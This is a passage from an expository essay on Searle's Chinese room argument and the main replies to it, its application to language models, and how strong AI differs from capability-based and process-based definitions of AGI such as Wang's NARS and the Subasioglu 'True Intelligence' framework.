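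Searle answered by supposing that the man memorises the rule book and the symbols, does every calculation in his head and works outdoors. The man still understands no Chinese. Since everything in the system is now in him, Searle concluded that the system doesn't understand Chinese either.

That last step is doubtful, because part of a person can do things that the person can't. The philosopher Jack Copeland, whose reply the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes, gives the example of catching a cricket ball. He argues that parts of the brain solve tensor equations to guide the catch, but few cricketers could solve one on paper. Similarly, something inside the man might understand Chinese without his knowing it.

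Searle had considered a version of this objection, in which the man contains one subsystem for English and another for Chinese. He replied that the two are not even remotely alike, because the English subsystem knows that "hamburger" refers to hamburgers, while the Chinese one knows only which squiggle follows which. But this assumes what he needed to prove. Someone who thinks the Chinese subsystem understands will say that it does know which symbol refers to hamburgers, and that the English-speaking man has no access to this knowledge.

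Searle had a stronger argument when he asked what reason there was to believe in a subsystem that understands Chinese. The only reason he could find was that the man's answers would pass the Turing test, and whether passing shows understanding was part of the dispute. He also thought the same reasoning would imply that his stomach understands something, since it too processes information at some level of description. A defender of strong AI can answer that only the right program produces understanding, and that nobody has shown that a stomach runs a program for conversing in Chinese.

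To block Searle's argument, supporters of the systems reply only need to show that the system might understand when the man does not, and this remains possible even if he memorises the rules. They would need better evidence than good answers to show that the system does understand.

### A mind distinct from the man and the room

Other critics doubt that the system of man, paper and rules is the right thing to credit with understanding. Their argument, called the virtual mind reply, is that running the program might create a new mind, distinct from both the man and the system. The AI researcher Marvin Minsky was among those who suggested it in 1980, and Cole, who wrote the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on the argument, developed it in the 1990s.

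Cole compares such minds with the characters in a video game. One character may be clever and speak Chinese, while another is stupid and speaks only English. The console can't be both clever and stupid, so these traits must belong to the characters, not the console.

Cole also points out that Searle said very little about the conversation in the room. Schank's program could answer only a few questions about what happened in a restaurant. To pass for a native speaker in open conversation, the room would also have to answer questions such as "How tall are you?" and "What did you have for breakfast?" The answers wouldn't describe Searle or draw on his memories or opinions. The same program might also answer questions in Korean, describing different memories and denying that it knew any Chinese. There would then seem to be two speakers in the room besides Searle. Cole concludes that if running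 the program creates any understanding, it belongs to someone other than Searle, so Searle's ignorance of Chinese can't show that no understanding exists.

Cole's argument shows who would understand Chinese if anyone did, but not that anyone does. A character in a novel also has a height, a past and opinions that differ from the typesetter's, but understands nothing. The mathematical physicist Roger Penrose objected in 2002 that it is very implausible for a "disembodied" understanding to accompany a person's calculations without affecting that person's own consciousness. He may be right, but few people have reliable intuitions about such a case.

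The virtual mind reply also requires a small change to the thesis. Searle defined strong AI as the view that the programmed computer is a mind. A supporter of the reply would say instead that a computer can produce a mind by running a program without being a mind itself, as a game console produces a character.

### Robots and simulated brains

Several of Searle's critics conceded that the room contains no understanding but thought a different machine might understand. According to the robot reply, the man can't know what the Chinese word for "hamburger" means because he has no way to connect it with actual hamburgers. A computer in a robot body could make that connection by seeing hamburgers through a camera and picking them up with mechanical arms.

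Searle replied that this already gives up strong AI, since it makes understanding depend on causal relations with the world as well as on a program. He also denied that the robot would understand. Suppose the man sits in a room inside the robot, where some of the symbols he receives come from its camera and some of those he sends out move its legs. He doesn't know this, so the camera's signals are only more symbols to him, and he understands no more than before.

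The philosopher Jerry Fodor accepted that running a program is not sufficient for having beliefs, but he rejected Searle's answer about the robot. Some theories hold that a state inside a system is about kiwis, for example, if it has the right causal connection to kiwis. A connection that passes through a man looking up symbols may be the wrong kind, but Fodor argued that this doesn't show that every connection would fail. His argument seems correct, and it leaves open whether a robot could understand. It doesn't rescue strong AI as Searle defined it, because understanding would require the right causal connection as well as the program.

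In the brain simulator reply, the same computer runs a different program, which simulates every nerve firing in the brain of a native Chinese speaker reading a story in Chinese. If the computer doesn't understand the story, it is hard to see why the speaker does.

Searle found this an odd thing for a supporter of strong AI to say, because the appeal of the thesis was that people could understand the mind without studying the brain. He then replaced the room with a system of water pipes. Each connection between pipes corresponds to a synapse, a junction between nerve cells, and the man opens and closes valves following his instructions. After all the right "firings", the Chinese answers come out at the far end. Searle thought it obvious that neither the man nor the pipes understood Chinese. In his view, the simulation copies the pattern of firings but leaves out the brain's power to cause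 mental states.

The man's ignorance matters less here than in the original room. He only works the valves, so the argument relies more on the intuition that plumbing can't understand. To challenge that intuition, some philosophers imagine replacing a person's neurons one at a time with artificial devices that respond to signals in exactly the same way. The person would go on talking as before. If Searle is right and the devices only carry out a program, the person would at some point stop meaning anything by the words. Searle would have to explain when that happened and whether the person would notice.

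In his Scientific American article *Is the Brain's Mind a Computer Program?*, Searle (1990) extended his argument to neural networks, whose units work in parallel. He imagined a "Chinese gym" full of English speakers, each doing the job of one unit. Nobody in the gym understands Chinese, and he thought the gym as a whole had no way to learn what the symbols meant. He added that a serial machine can carry out any computation a parallel machine can, so the man in the original room could do the same work alone.

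In *Could a Machine Think?*, published in the same issue, Churchland and Churchland (1990) replied that no single neuron in a person's brain understands English either. They also calculated that a gym simulating a whole human brain would need at least 10¹⁴ people, more than 10,000 times Earth's population. A brain has about 10¹¹ neurons with an average of over 10³ connections each, and the simulation would need a person for every neuron and a child to run messages along every connection. They thought it would be natural to assume that such a system could think if it faithfully copied a brain's pathways.

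### Behaviour, other minds and future machines

The combination reply puts the previous proposals together in one hypothetical robot. A computer in the robot's skull simulates a whole human brain, and the robot's behaviour is indistinguishable from a person's. Supporters of the reply say that we would surely have to attribute intentionality to the robot as a single system.

Searle agreed that we would find it "irresistible" to believe the robot had a mind, as long as we knew nothing else about it. Its appearance and behaviour would be enough to convince us, even without the simulated brain. But if we then learned that a formal program accounted for its behaviour, we would stop believing it had a mind and regard it as an ingenious mechanical dummy. He contrasted the robot with dogs, which we credit with mental states because we can't otherwise make sense of their behaviour and because they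 have eyes, noses and skin made of much the same stuff as ours.

Searle's prediction about how people would react may be wrong. Someone who had lived with the robot for years might well go on believing that it had a mind. Whether people ought to change their view is a separate question. A complete account of a friend's behaviour in terms of nerve cells wouldn't prove that the friend had no mind, so explaining the robot's behaviour without mentioning mental states can't by itself show that the robot has no mind. Searle needs the further claim that brains cause mental states and programs do not.

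Defenders of the other minds reply argue that if behaviour is our only evidence that other people understand Chinese, we should also credit a computer that behaves the same way with understanding it. Searle answered briefly that he was asking what understanding is, not how we find out that someone has it, and he thought the room showed that the right computations and output could exist without it. Cole suggests in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy that this answer may be too short. If humans met aliens who spoke fluent English, they would presumably credit them with understanding before examining their brains. Searle would then have to explain why the same behaviour from a computer would not justify the same conclusion.

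In the many mansions reply, Searle's critics argued that engineers would eventually build devices with the causal processes that Searle thought understanding required, whatever those turned out to be, and that this would be artificial intelligence too. Searle objected only that this changed the thesis he was arguing against. He had found strong AI interesting because it was a precise thesis, that mental processes are computations on formal symbols. If "AI" means any artificial means of producing a mind, his argument doesn't apply to it.

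### Syntax and semantics

Searle later restated the argument without the room. Syntax, in his use, concerns the shapes of symbols and the rules for manipulating them, and semantics concerns what they mean. In the version that Searle gave in 1990, three premises, which he called axioms, lead to a conclusion:

1. Computer programs are formal, or syntactic.
2. Human minds have mental contents, or semantics.
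3. Syntax by itself neither constitutes semantics nor is sufficient for it.
4. Therefore, programs neither constitute minds nor are sufficient for them.

Searle's argument depends mostly on the third premise. The first follows from how computer scientists define programs, and most people accept the second because their own thoughts are about things. Given those two, the third is already close to the conclusion. Churchland and Churchland put its share of the argument at "90 percent" and accused Searle of begging the question, because researchers in classical AI were trying to find out whether the right manipulation of symbols could produce understanding.

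Searle supported the premise in two ways. He wrote that the Chinese room had demonstrated it, in which case every objection to the room is also an objection to the premise. He also called it a logical truth, which would make the room only an illustration. To show this, he imagined getting bored in the room and treating the symbols as chess moves, while someone looking through the window might interpret them as stock market predictions. The symbols and rules are the same under both interpretations, so Searle concluded that they can't determine which one is correct.

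The example works well for symbols written in a book, but it is less clear that it works for a computer, which is a physical machine whose states cause one another. The philosopher David Chalmers makes this point with a parody, retold in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. In the parody, recipes are syntactic, syntax is not sufficient for crumbliness, and cakes are crumbly, so following a recipe can't be sufficient for making a cake. This reasoning leaves out what happens when someone carries out the recipe. Likewise, a running program organises causes and effects in a real machine, and these might give its states a meaning that a written program lacks.

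Searle replied that if the meaning comes from the physical properties of the machine, then the program alone is not responsible for it, and strong AI is still false. But this reply treats the program and the physical machine as the only two possible sources of meaning. A functionalist would say the meaning comes from the pattern of causes that the program sets up, which is physical but could exist in many different materials. Searle and his critics probably disagree most deeply about whether that pattern is "just syntax".

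### The luminous room

Churchland and Churchland attacked the syntax premise with an argument about light that has the same form as Searle's. Its premises are that electricity and magnetism are forces, that the essential property of light is luminance, and that forces by themselves neither constitute luminance nor are sufficient for it. Its conclusion is that electricity and magnetism neither constitute light nor are sufficient for it. That conclusion is false, since light consists of electromagnetic waves, as James Clerk Maxwell proposed in 1864.

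Churchland and Churchland thought Searle wrongly assumed that if understanding were present in the Chinese room, he would be able to detect it. They compared him to an imagined critic of Maxwell's theory that light consists of electromagnetic waves. The critic describes a man in a dark room pumping a magnet up and down. If Maxwell is right, the critic argues, the moving magnet produces electromagnetic waves and should light up the room, but the room stays pitch black. The magnet does produce waves of the kind Maxwell described, but they are far too weak for human eyes and oscillate too slowly by a factor of about 10¹⁵. The critic wrongly assumes that he would see any luminance that was present.

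Paul and Patricia Churchland argued that Searle didn't know whether his premise that syntax alone is not sufficient for meaning was true, and that people who understand so little about meaning should leave the question to research. They did not claim to know that the premise was false, and they did not think that the Chinese room understands Chinese. They expected classical AI to fail for a different reason: its programs were bad at things brains do quickly, such as recognising objects.

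Searle replied that the comparison fails because electromagnetic waves have physical effects and formal symbols do not. A symbol, considered purely as a symbol, can cause only the next step of the program. Scientists had to investigate what electromagnetic radiation does, but in his view there is nothing further to discover about ones and zeros.

The luminous room weakens the support that the Chinese room gives the premise, because the man in the Chinese room may fail to notice understanding just as someone can fail to notice light. It doesn't affect Searle's other argument, that the same symbols can have any number of interpretations. That argument depends on whether a running program is more than a set of symbols.

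### What Searle granted

Searle held that machines can think. "We are precisely such machines," he wrote, meaning that humans are physical systems that think. He also thought that people might build a thinking machine, since an artificial nervous system sufficiently like ours would produce the same effects. Other materials might produce them too. Martians might have minds even if their brains were made of something else, just as photosynthesis might be possible with a chemistry different from chlorophyll's.

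Searle accepted that a digital computer can think, in a trivial sense. If the term covers anything that can correctly be described at some level as running a program, he thought it included the human brain, which thinks. But he denied that anything could think solely because it ran the right program.

Searle held that minds depend on the brain's causal powers, meaning whatever in the brain's biology produces mental states. In 1990 he added a fourth axiom to his argument, that brains cause minds. From this he concluded that any other system that causes minds must have causal powers at least equivalent to a brain's. Similarly, an electric engine that drives a car as fast as a petrol engine needs at least the same power output, but it can work in a completely different way.

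This requirement does little to identify which machines would qualify. Churchland and Churchland pointed out that brains have many causal powers that can't be relevant, such as smelling bad when they rot. Experiments have to determine which ones matter. They described chips that Carver Mead's group at the California Institute of Technology had modelled on a cat's retina and a barn owl's cochlea, the part of the ear that turns sound into nerve signals. The chips responded to real light and sound much as those organs do, without any of the brain's chemicals. This shows that at least some of the work of a nervous system doesn't depend on biochemistry, although nobody would say that such a retina sees anything by itself.

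Searle also argued that people confuse simulating a thing with duplicating it. A computer simulation of a rainstorm doesn't get anyone wet, and a simulation of digestion doesn't digest a pizza, so he saw no reason why a simulation of understanding should understand. The comparison is persuasive only if understanding resembles rain in the relevant way. A computer that simulates a chess player makes moves that count in a real game. If understanding consists of processing information in the right way, a good enough simulation might actually understand. Searle denied that understanding consists of this, but the rainstorm example gives no independent reason to agree with him.

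### Language models and the continuing dispute

Schank's group wrote its program's knowledge of restaurants by hand, and the program could rarely surprise its builders. Developers train large language models on enormous amounts of text, and the results often surprise them. These models can also explain what a hamburger is and how it differs from the word "hamburger".

Searle's thought experiment still applies to language models in principle, because their calculations consist of arithmetic that a person could do by hand without knowing what the numbers represent. A model with 100 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training, typically needs about 200 billion arithmetic operations to produce each word or part of a word. At one operation per second, that would take a person more than 6,000 years.

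The philosopher Daniel Dennett thinks the room's slowness matters, because a creature that can't work things out in time to act on them isn't intelligent in practice. The philosopher Tim Maudlin replies that speed is irrelevant to understanding. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy supports Maudlin with the example of aliens who process information a thousand times faster than we do, whose existence would not show that we fail to understand our own languages. But the slowness may make people's intuitions about the room unreliable, since nothing they have credited with understanding works that slowly.

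Searle and the Churchlands would probably have disagreed about language models for the same reasons they disagreed about earlier neural networks. The Churchlands held that a neural network transforms patterns of activity and does not fundamentally work by applying rules to symbols, so they thought the Chinese room argument would not threaten such networks even if it were sound. Searle answered that conventional computers can run the same networks one step at a time. The man in the room could run a language model the same way, and it is hard to see why the argument would work against Schank's program but not against a language model.

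The robot reply suggests a different way language models might understand. Their training text comes from people who have seen and eaten hamburgers, so the models have at least an indirect causal connection with hamburgers. In 2024 the philosophers Simon Goldstein and Benjamin Levinstein argued that language models meet the conditions that several theories set for mental representation, including theories based on causal connections. They found the evidence inconclusive on whether the models also have the dispositions to act that beliefs and desires require. Searle would not have accepted these theories of meaning, because he thought meaning depends on consciousness.

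Asking a language model whether it understands language does not help establish whether it does, because a system trained on human writing could claim or deny understanding in either case. When Cole questioned ChatGPT for the 2024 revision of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, ChatGPT first answered that it understood English words, but later agreed that Searle's argument applied to it and that it lacked genuine comprehension.

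The two sides may also mean different things by "understanding". In 1980 Searle argued about understanding and intentionality, but by 2010 he described his conclusion as being about "consciousness or intentionality". Cole notes that the original argument doesn't directly support this change. Someone could hold that a program produces understanding of a language without subjective experience, or that a robot has the consciousness of a dog without understanding any language. The psychologist Steven Pinker suggests that Searle was only exploring how people use the English word "understand".

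Searle also changed his objection to strong AI, arguing from the 1990s that the thesis lacks a clear sense because something is a computer only relative to someone who interprets it as one. On this view, even the molecules in a wall could count as running a word processor, if some pattern in their movements matched the program's structure. Chalmers and the philosopher Ned Block reply that such a match is not enough, because a computer running a word processor would also have responded correctly if someone had pressed a different key, and the wall would not.

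Cole writes that if machines come to use language as well as people in every situation, "real" understanding may turn out to be undetectable and make no difference to anything. Searle thought he could detect it in his own case by comparing what it is like to read English with what it is like to shuffle Chinese symbols. In the Chinese room argument, he tried to apply that test to a machine by imagining himself in its place. Supporters of the systems and virtual mind replies doubt that the man in the room can tell whether understanding is present.

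## How Searle's thesis differs from a functional definition of AGI

A functional, or capability-based, definition classifies a machine as AGI by what it can do, so the dispute over the Chinese room does not affect which machines qualify. Under such a definition, the room's ability to converse counts in full whether or not anything in it understands Chinese. Searle's strong AI is the claim that a suitably programmed computer has a mind, whereas a functional definition is a criterion for classifying machines. Most of the other differences follow from this.

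| | Strong AI | A functional definition of AGI |
|---|---|---|
| Kind of statement | A theory of mind | A rule for using the term "AGI" |
| Subject | Programs | What systems achieve on tasks |
| Relevant evidence | Findings and arguments about what understanding consists in | Test results, once people have agreed on the rule |
| What would refute it | Proof that a system could run any program and still not understand | Nothing refutes the rule, but failed tasks refute the claim that a system meets it |

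### The four differences

A theory of mind is true or false whatever words people use. If Google DeepMind decided to reserve "AGI" for superhuman systems, it would not have discovered anything about machines. Critics can object that a definition is vague or ignores something important, but they can't show that it is false. Once people agree on a definition, though, whether a particular system is AGI is a factual question.

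Searle wrote that strong AI "is about programs, and programs are not machines". Suppose a computer and a man with pencil and paper run the same program for translating letters. According to strong AI, if running the program is enough for understanding, both produce it. Their capabilities differ greatly, since the computer finishes in seconds and the man may need centuries. The two pocket calculators have the same capability but run different programs, so a supporter of strong AI could consistently hold that one understands and the other doesn't.

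Test results are the main evidence about capability, but evidence about strong AI has to concern what mental states depend on. Some of that evidence may come from brain research. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions studies of anaesthesia which suggest that people lose consciousness when the flow of information through the cortex breaks down. Functionalism gains support if consciousness depends on that flow, and Searle's view gains support if it depends on lower-level biology. The studies can't show which is true, because a drug that interrupts the flow of information in a brain also alters its chemistry.

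Strong AI is only the claim that some program is enough for understanding, so showing that Schank's story program understood nothing would not refute it. A supporter could propose a better program. This is why Searle allowed the man in the room "any formal program you like". Searle also responded to the AI pioneer John McCarthy, who had written in 1979 that machines as simple as thermostats can have beliefs. Searle answered that the study of the mind starts from such facts as that people have beliefs and thermostats don't, so a theory that denies this is false. A functional definition of AGI doesn't face this objection, because even if thermostats had beliefs, they could still only control the heating and so wouldn't qualify as AGI.

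In 2002, Herbert Simon and Eisenstadt tried to make strong AI testable. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they accepted that Searle had refuted "logical strong AI", the thesis that any program that passes the Turing test must understand. They defended "empirical strong AI", the thesis that a programmed computer can convincingly meet the ordinary criteria for understanding. One of their criteria was that, for each word, a system should have a condition for applying it that picks out the right things, and they argued that three existing programs met this criterion. Their approach resembles applying a functional definition, since it sets criteria and checks systems against them. But Searle could agree that the programs met the criteria and still deny that meeting them amounts to understanding.

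### Four combinations of capability and mind

If capability and having a mind are separate matters, a system can have both, either one alone, or neither.

| Case | Example | Broadly capable? | Has a mind? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capable with a mind | A competent adult | Yes | Yes |
| Capable without a mind | A robot that behaves just like a person because it runs a program | Yes | No, according to Searle |
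| Minded but not generally capable | An infant or a dog | No | Yes |
| Neither | An adding machine | No | No |

People and dogs can't be AGI because they aren't artificial, but they show that a mind can exist with or without general capability. The robot from the combination reply is a better example of a capable system without a mind than the Chinese room, which only answers questions. The robot can do whatever a person can, so it would be AGI by almost any functional definition, but Searle would still call it a mechanical dummy.

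Whether such a robot is possible is the most disputed question in the table. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises an evolutionary difficulty for the view that it is. Natural selection acts on behaviour, so if a creature could behave exactly as we do without understanding anything, understanding would give us no advantage, and it would be puzzling that we have it. Searle could reply that understanding came with the kind of brain that happened to evolve, much as the redness of blood came with haemoglobin. The puzzle makes his position less attractive but doesn't show that such a robot is impossible.

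Suppose a program gave a computer the mind of a six-month-old child. Strong AI's claim that a program can be enough for a mind would be true, but the computer would fail nearly every task on any list used to define AGI. Bergmann and Downie note that strong AI is "not explicitly concerned with relative performance on various tasks". They think people confuse it with AGI by assuming that consciousness is either a prerequisite or a consequence of general intelligence. On either assumption, every generally capable system would have a mind. But even if we discovered that this was true, "AGI" and "strong AI" would still have different meanings.

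Mumuni and Mumuni (2025), in *Large language models for artificial general intelligence (AGI)*, come close to making this assumption. They call AGI "fundamentally different from Strong AI", which they describe as AI with real mental states and subjective experience. But they also call embodied sentience, the ability to have subjective experiences and feel sensations, "an essential capability" for general intelligence. The two statements are consistent if the first is about what the terms mean and the second is about what engineers would have to build. Even so, if the second is true, every AGI would have the subjective experience that was supposed to distinguish strong AI. Like Bergmann and Downie, they treat strong AI as a kind of system instead of a thesis.

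### What the room shows about performance

Searle stipulated that the man in the Chinese room gives perfect answers. His argument therefore counts against inferring understanding from performance, but it gives no reason to expect computers to perform poorly. Using it to show that computers will never translate well would need the extra premise that good translation requires understanding, whereas Searle assumed that the man could answer perfectly without understanding Chinese.

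Searle also distinguished capability from mind when he wrote that his adding machine "has calculating capacities, but no intentionality". He thought a "residual behaviorism" tempted AI researchers to attribute minds to computers, because it led them to assume that a system whose inputs and outputs matched a person's must have matching mental states too.

Some critics questioned Searle's stipulation that the program could pass the Turing test. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Robert Damper complained in 2001 that a program able to pass the test in Chinese was so far beyond existing technology as to be science fiction. That objection is weak, because Searle was asking what would follow if such a program existed. The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad raised a more interesting doubt, asking whether any system could pass the test without drawing on abilities to sense and move.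 If none could, a program confined to a room would eventually fail. But this is a claim about capability, which researchers can investigate by building programs and questioning them. Morris and colleagues observed in 2023 that language models pass some versions of the test, which is evidence against Harnad's suggestion, at least for those versions.

Legg and Hutter defined intelligence as a capability, and wrote in *Universal Intelligence* that their approach was "simply to not care whether an agent looks intelligent on the inside". They read Searle as arguing that a machine could appear intelligent without "real intelligence", and they observed that his objection would apply to any test that considers only external behaviour. Testers need to answer that objection if they want to conclude that the machine has a mind, but not if they only want to know what it can do.

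Building a highly capable system wouldn't prove strong AI. As Searle noted, people's reasons for crediting his imagined robot with a mind would have nothing to do with its program. Even if they were right that it had a mind, that mind might depend on the robot's hardware, or on years of dealing with people and objects. To support strong AI, researchers would have to run the same program on very different machines and find understanding each time. They would also need a way to detect understanding other than measuring performance.

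### Functionalism and human-like thought

Someone who accepts Searle's whole argument against strong AI and functionalism can still define AGI by performance and agree that a particular machine qualifies. Strong AI is a functionalist thesis, and Searle wrote that in both strong AI and functionalism "what matters are programs". His dispute with functionalism is separate from the question of whether to define AGI functionally, though readers can easily confuse the two.

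SIUE's *Searle*, a set of university notes on Searle's 1990 article, states that functionalism is committed to strong AI. This is true of functionalists who think that running the right program is enough to give a system's states the right causal roles, but others include connections to the outside world in those roles. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Georges Rey defended functionalism by arguing that the isolated Chinese room is not functionally equivalent to a real Chinese speaker, who senses things and acts on them. He also complained that Searle treated functionalism as behaviourism and ignored that it is concerned with how a system produces its answers. A functionalist can therefore agree with Searle that good answers don't prove understanding.

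*A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (2026) confuses the two disputes. It fairly criticizes the main replies to Searle for arguing about who or what understands Chinese without defining understanding, which lets him dismiss any candidate as not "real understanding". But it then defines intelligence instead. In one example, the room's book contains rules for multiplying by repeated addition, and the paper concludes that the book contains intelligence produced by its author's understanding. Searle could accept this use of "intelligence" and still ask whether anything in the room understood the multiplication. The paper also describes him as requiring the causal powers of biological neurons, although he allowed that Martians with quite different brains might have minds.

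Searle attributed two claims to supporters of strong AI. The first, that the right program is enough for understanding, could be true of a program that worked very differently from a human mind. Only the second, that the program explains human cognition, requires the computer to work as people do. It is therefore a mistake, though a common one, to think that strong AI is about whether machines think as people do. Searle blurred the distinction a little himself when he described strong AI as the view that programmed computers have cognitive states and that their programs "thereby explain human cognition". The explanation doesn't follow, because if two different programs could both produce understanding, people might be running only one of them, or neither.

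Searle's argument doesn't depend on which formal principles a machine uses, so a human-like program wouldn't have satisfied him. Even if Chinese speakers turned out, "by some miracle", to run exactly Schank's program, he wrote, the same program would produce no understanding in a set of water pipes. His argument would therefore still apply to a computer that met a process-based definition requiring it to follow the same steps as a person.

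### Morris and colleagues on strong AI

Morris and colleagues discuss Searle under the heading "Strong AI – Systems Possessing Consciousness" and call this way of defining AGI "process-oriented". Bergmann and Downie repeat the heading almost word for word in their list of definitions. Together, the heading and the label "process-oriented" contain two separate claims, that strong AI is about consciousness and that having a mind is a matter of process.

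The claim about consciousness fits Searle's later work better than his 1980 paper. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Chalmers wrote in 1996 that Searle's later writings show that consciousness is the real issue, because Searle held that a system can't have intentionality without it. But the 1980 sentence that Morris and colleagues quote under their heading mentions understanding and "other cognitive states", not consciousness, which Searle's paper mentions only in passing. In a note, Searle counted beliefs and desires as intentional states but excluded undirected anxiety, which a person can feel. So by his own examples, being conscious is different from having a state that is about something. In *Chinese room argument*, a 1998 entry in the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Robert Van Gulick keeps to the original thesis by defining strong AI as the view that running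 a program is sufficient for "contentful mental states".

There is a good case for grouping mind with process, because nobody can determine either from a system's performance. Morris and colleagues wanted a definition that people could apply by measuring performance, so they would exclude requirements about a machine's method as well as its mind. Searle also ties minds to what goes on inside a system. He wrote that when we credit a lifelike robot with mental states, we suppose that it has "an inner mechanism capable of producing such mental states".

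The case against grouping Searle's thesis with process-based definitions is that having a mind is not a kind of mechanism, even if it depends on one. An engineer who knows every step of a machine's operation still needs a theory of mind to conclude anything about its mental states. Some theories even allow two systems with identical processes to differ mentally. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Fred Dretske held that genuine beliefs require the right history of learning or natural selection. If lightning struck a swamp and by chance assembled a perfect copy of a living person, the copy's brain would work exactly as the original's does, but on Dretske's theory the copy would have no beliefs. Many people find that hard to accept, but the theory clearly isn't a contradiction in terms, as it would be if having a mind were simply a kind of process.

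The case against classing thinking as a process is stronger, but it doesn't affect the main reason Morris and colleagues gave for setting strong AI aside, which is that there is no agreed test for consciousness. They also correctly distinguished whether a machine can think from what it can do, calling the two questions "orthogonal". From this they concluded that AGI should be defined by "capabilities rather than processes", which implicitly classes thinking as a process.

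The classification matters most where "Levels of AGI" suggests that research into the internal workings of networks may one day make process-oriented metrics possible. Such research could show whether a model looks up its answers or works them out. Whether it could also show that the model understands them depends on which theory of mind is correct. Some functionalists would expect a full enough description of the model's internal states to show whether it understands. Searle would not, because the man in his Chinese room has the whole program and still doesn't understand Chinese.

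## What process-based definitions require and how they could be checked

Under a process-based definition, a machine could do every task as well as people do and still not be AGI, because it does them in the wrong way. Writers disagree about what the right way is. Some say the machine must resemble the brain. Others say it must use a particular principle of learning and reasoning, be organised like human cognition, or have conscious experience. A system could meet one of these requirements and fail the rest.

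### Brains, principles and experience

Gubrud's 1997 definition includes a requirement that systems rival the human brain in complexity and speed. Counting parts is the simplest way to check complexity, but it is a poor guide to intelligence. In 2014 the neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel and her colleagues estimated that an African elephant's brain has about 257 billion neurons, three times as many as a human brain. Most of them are in the cerebellum, which is best known for coordinating movement. To exclude elephants, a test of complexity would have to specify which neurons or connections matter, and that requires a theory of what those parts of the brain do.

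Since the 1990s, the computer scientist Pei Wang has instead defined intelligence by a principle, the capacity of a system to adapt to its environment while working with insufficient knowledge and resources. The system must have limited memory and processing power, handle tasks that have deadlines and can arrive at any moment, and accept any new information, even if it contradicts its existing knowledge. A machine with a correct procedure for every problem and enough time to finish, such as the calculator that looks up its sums in a table, does not need intelligence in this sense.

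Wang built a reasoning program, NARS, on this principle. It attaches two numbers to each belief:

frequency = w⁺ / w

confidence = w / (w + 1)

Here w is the amount of evidence the program has about the belief, and w⁺ is the part of that evidence that supports it. After one white swan, the belief that swans are white has a frequency of 1 and a confidence of 0.5. After ten swans, nine of them white, the frequency is 0.9 and the confidence is about 0.91. Confidence never reaches 1, so the program can always revise a belief when it gets new evidence.

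Wang's definition sets no standard of performance, so a small program that revised its beliefs in this way would count as intelligent even if it were worse than a person at almost everything. Conversely, Legg and Hutter's measure ignores how much computation an agent uses, so an agent with unlimited computing time could score very highly without meeting Wang's definition.

It is also hard to check whether a system follows Wang's principle. Every real machine has limited resources, so a tester has to find out whether the way the machine works takes those limits into account. Developers usually leave a language model's parameters fixed after training, but the model can still use new information within a conversation. Whether this counts as adaptation depends on how long the change has to last.

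Kriuk (2026), in *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence*, proposes a requirement that is easier to check. He defines a stage between narrow and general AI in which a system performs competitively on diverse tasks without people having to set any hyperparameters, which are choices such as the size of a network or how fast it learns. Kriuk accepts that no existing system meets this standard. The choices people have to set are fairly easy to count, but the count describes how a system was made, not what happens inside it. If an engineer chose one network's settings by hand and a program chose the same settings for another, the two finished networks could be identical and still get different counts.

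Nobody can apply a definition that requires consciousness without a theory of which processes produce experience.

### Five components of "True Intelligence"

Subasioglu and Subasioglu require that a system be organised like human cognition. They revised their framework in 2026 so that others could apply it to real systems. They call their goal "True Intelligence" and accept that the name is not neutral. They draw on cognitive science and on cognitive architectures, which are programs designed to model the whole mind. For each of five components, they state what would count as evidence that a system has it.

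| Component | Its role | Evidence that a system has it |
|---|---|---|
| Embodied sensory fusion | Joins the senses and ties them to action | It represents at least two senses in one shared form, has learned at least one of them through its own actions, and can transfer what it learns between them |
| Core directives | Provide basic drives from which goals develop | It keeps exploring when outside rewards stop, and derives its smaller goals from its stated drives |
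| Dynamic schemata | Organise knowledge and revise it | It can change one piece of knowledge without full retraining, and apply existing knowledge in a new domain |
| Multi-expert architecture | Lets specialised parts work together | What one part knows constrains how another works, in both directions |
| Orchestration layer | Coordinates the parts and monitors the system's own thinking | It notices its own errors or low confidence and revises its answer without instruction |

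A schema is a framework that organises knowledge, such as a person's general idea of how materials behave. In Subasioglu and Subasioglu's example, an AI that has only learned to saw wood may fail to infer that it shouldn't saw fabric.

They also list a sixth component, interconnectedness, but they have no way to measure it. In a brain, researchers can identify networks by their anatomy and then measure how they interact. In an artificial system, researchers would have to identify the parts by how they work together, so measuring how well those parts work together would be circular.

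A system's level, from 1 to 5, is the number of components it has, subject to two rules. An orchestration layer counts only if the system also has specialised parts and dynamic schemata. Specialised parts count only if the system has either sensory fusion or dynamic schemata. A text-only program that updated its own store of knowledge and had its own drives would be at Level 2. The levels don't measure how close a system is to True Intelligence. Subasioglu and Subasioglu write that a Level 4 system without embodied senses is not four-fifths of the way there, because nothing else can make up for the lack of those senses.

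They applied the framework to four systems using published descriptions, without testing the systems. "Partial" means the question could not be settled from the descriptions.

| Component | Reasoning language model | Robotics model | Soar | LIDA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embodied sensory fusion | No | Yes | Partial | Partial |
| Core directives | No | No | No | Partial |
| Dynamic schemata | No | No | Yes | Yes |
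| Multi-expert architecture | Partial | Partial | Yes | Yes |
| Orchestration layer | Partial | No | Yes | Yes |
| Level | 1 at most | 1 to 2 | 3 | 3 |

Soar, which dates from the 1980s, selects one action at a time by applying rules. When its knowledge is not enough to choose an action, it treats the choice as a new problem to solve. LIDA is a partly built model of the mind in which pieces of information compete for attention. The language model fails the sensory fusion requirement because it learned from recorded data rather than from its own actions. It fails the core directives requirement because its goals come from training and it does nothing until prompted.

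The levels don't quite follow from the rules. The language model has neither sensory fusion nor dynamic schemata, so its specialised parts can't count, and it should be at Level 0. The robotics model's range allows for its partial verdict turning out to be a yes, while LIDA's score treats both of its partial verdicts as failures. Scored the same way as the robotics model, LIDA would range from 3 to 5. The stricter reading is reasonable for LIDA's drives, which are in the design but not in the working program. But the claim that no system in the table is close to Level 5 depends on that reading.

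Subasioglu and Subasioglu emphasise that the two older programs score highest, even though the modern models can do far more. They conclude that capability and "architectural completeness" have diverged, and that researchers who measure only capability will miss this.

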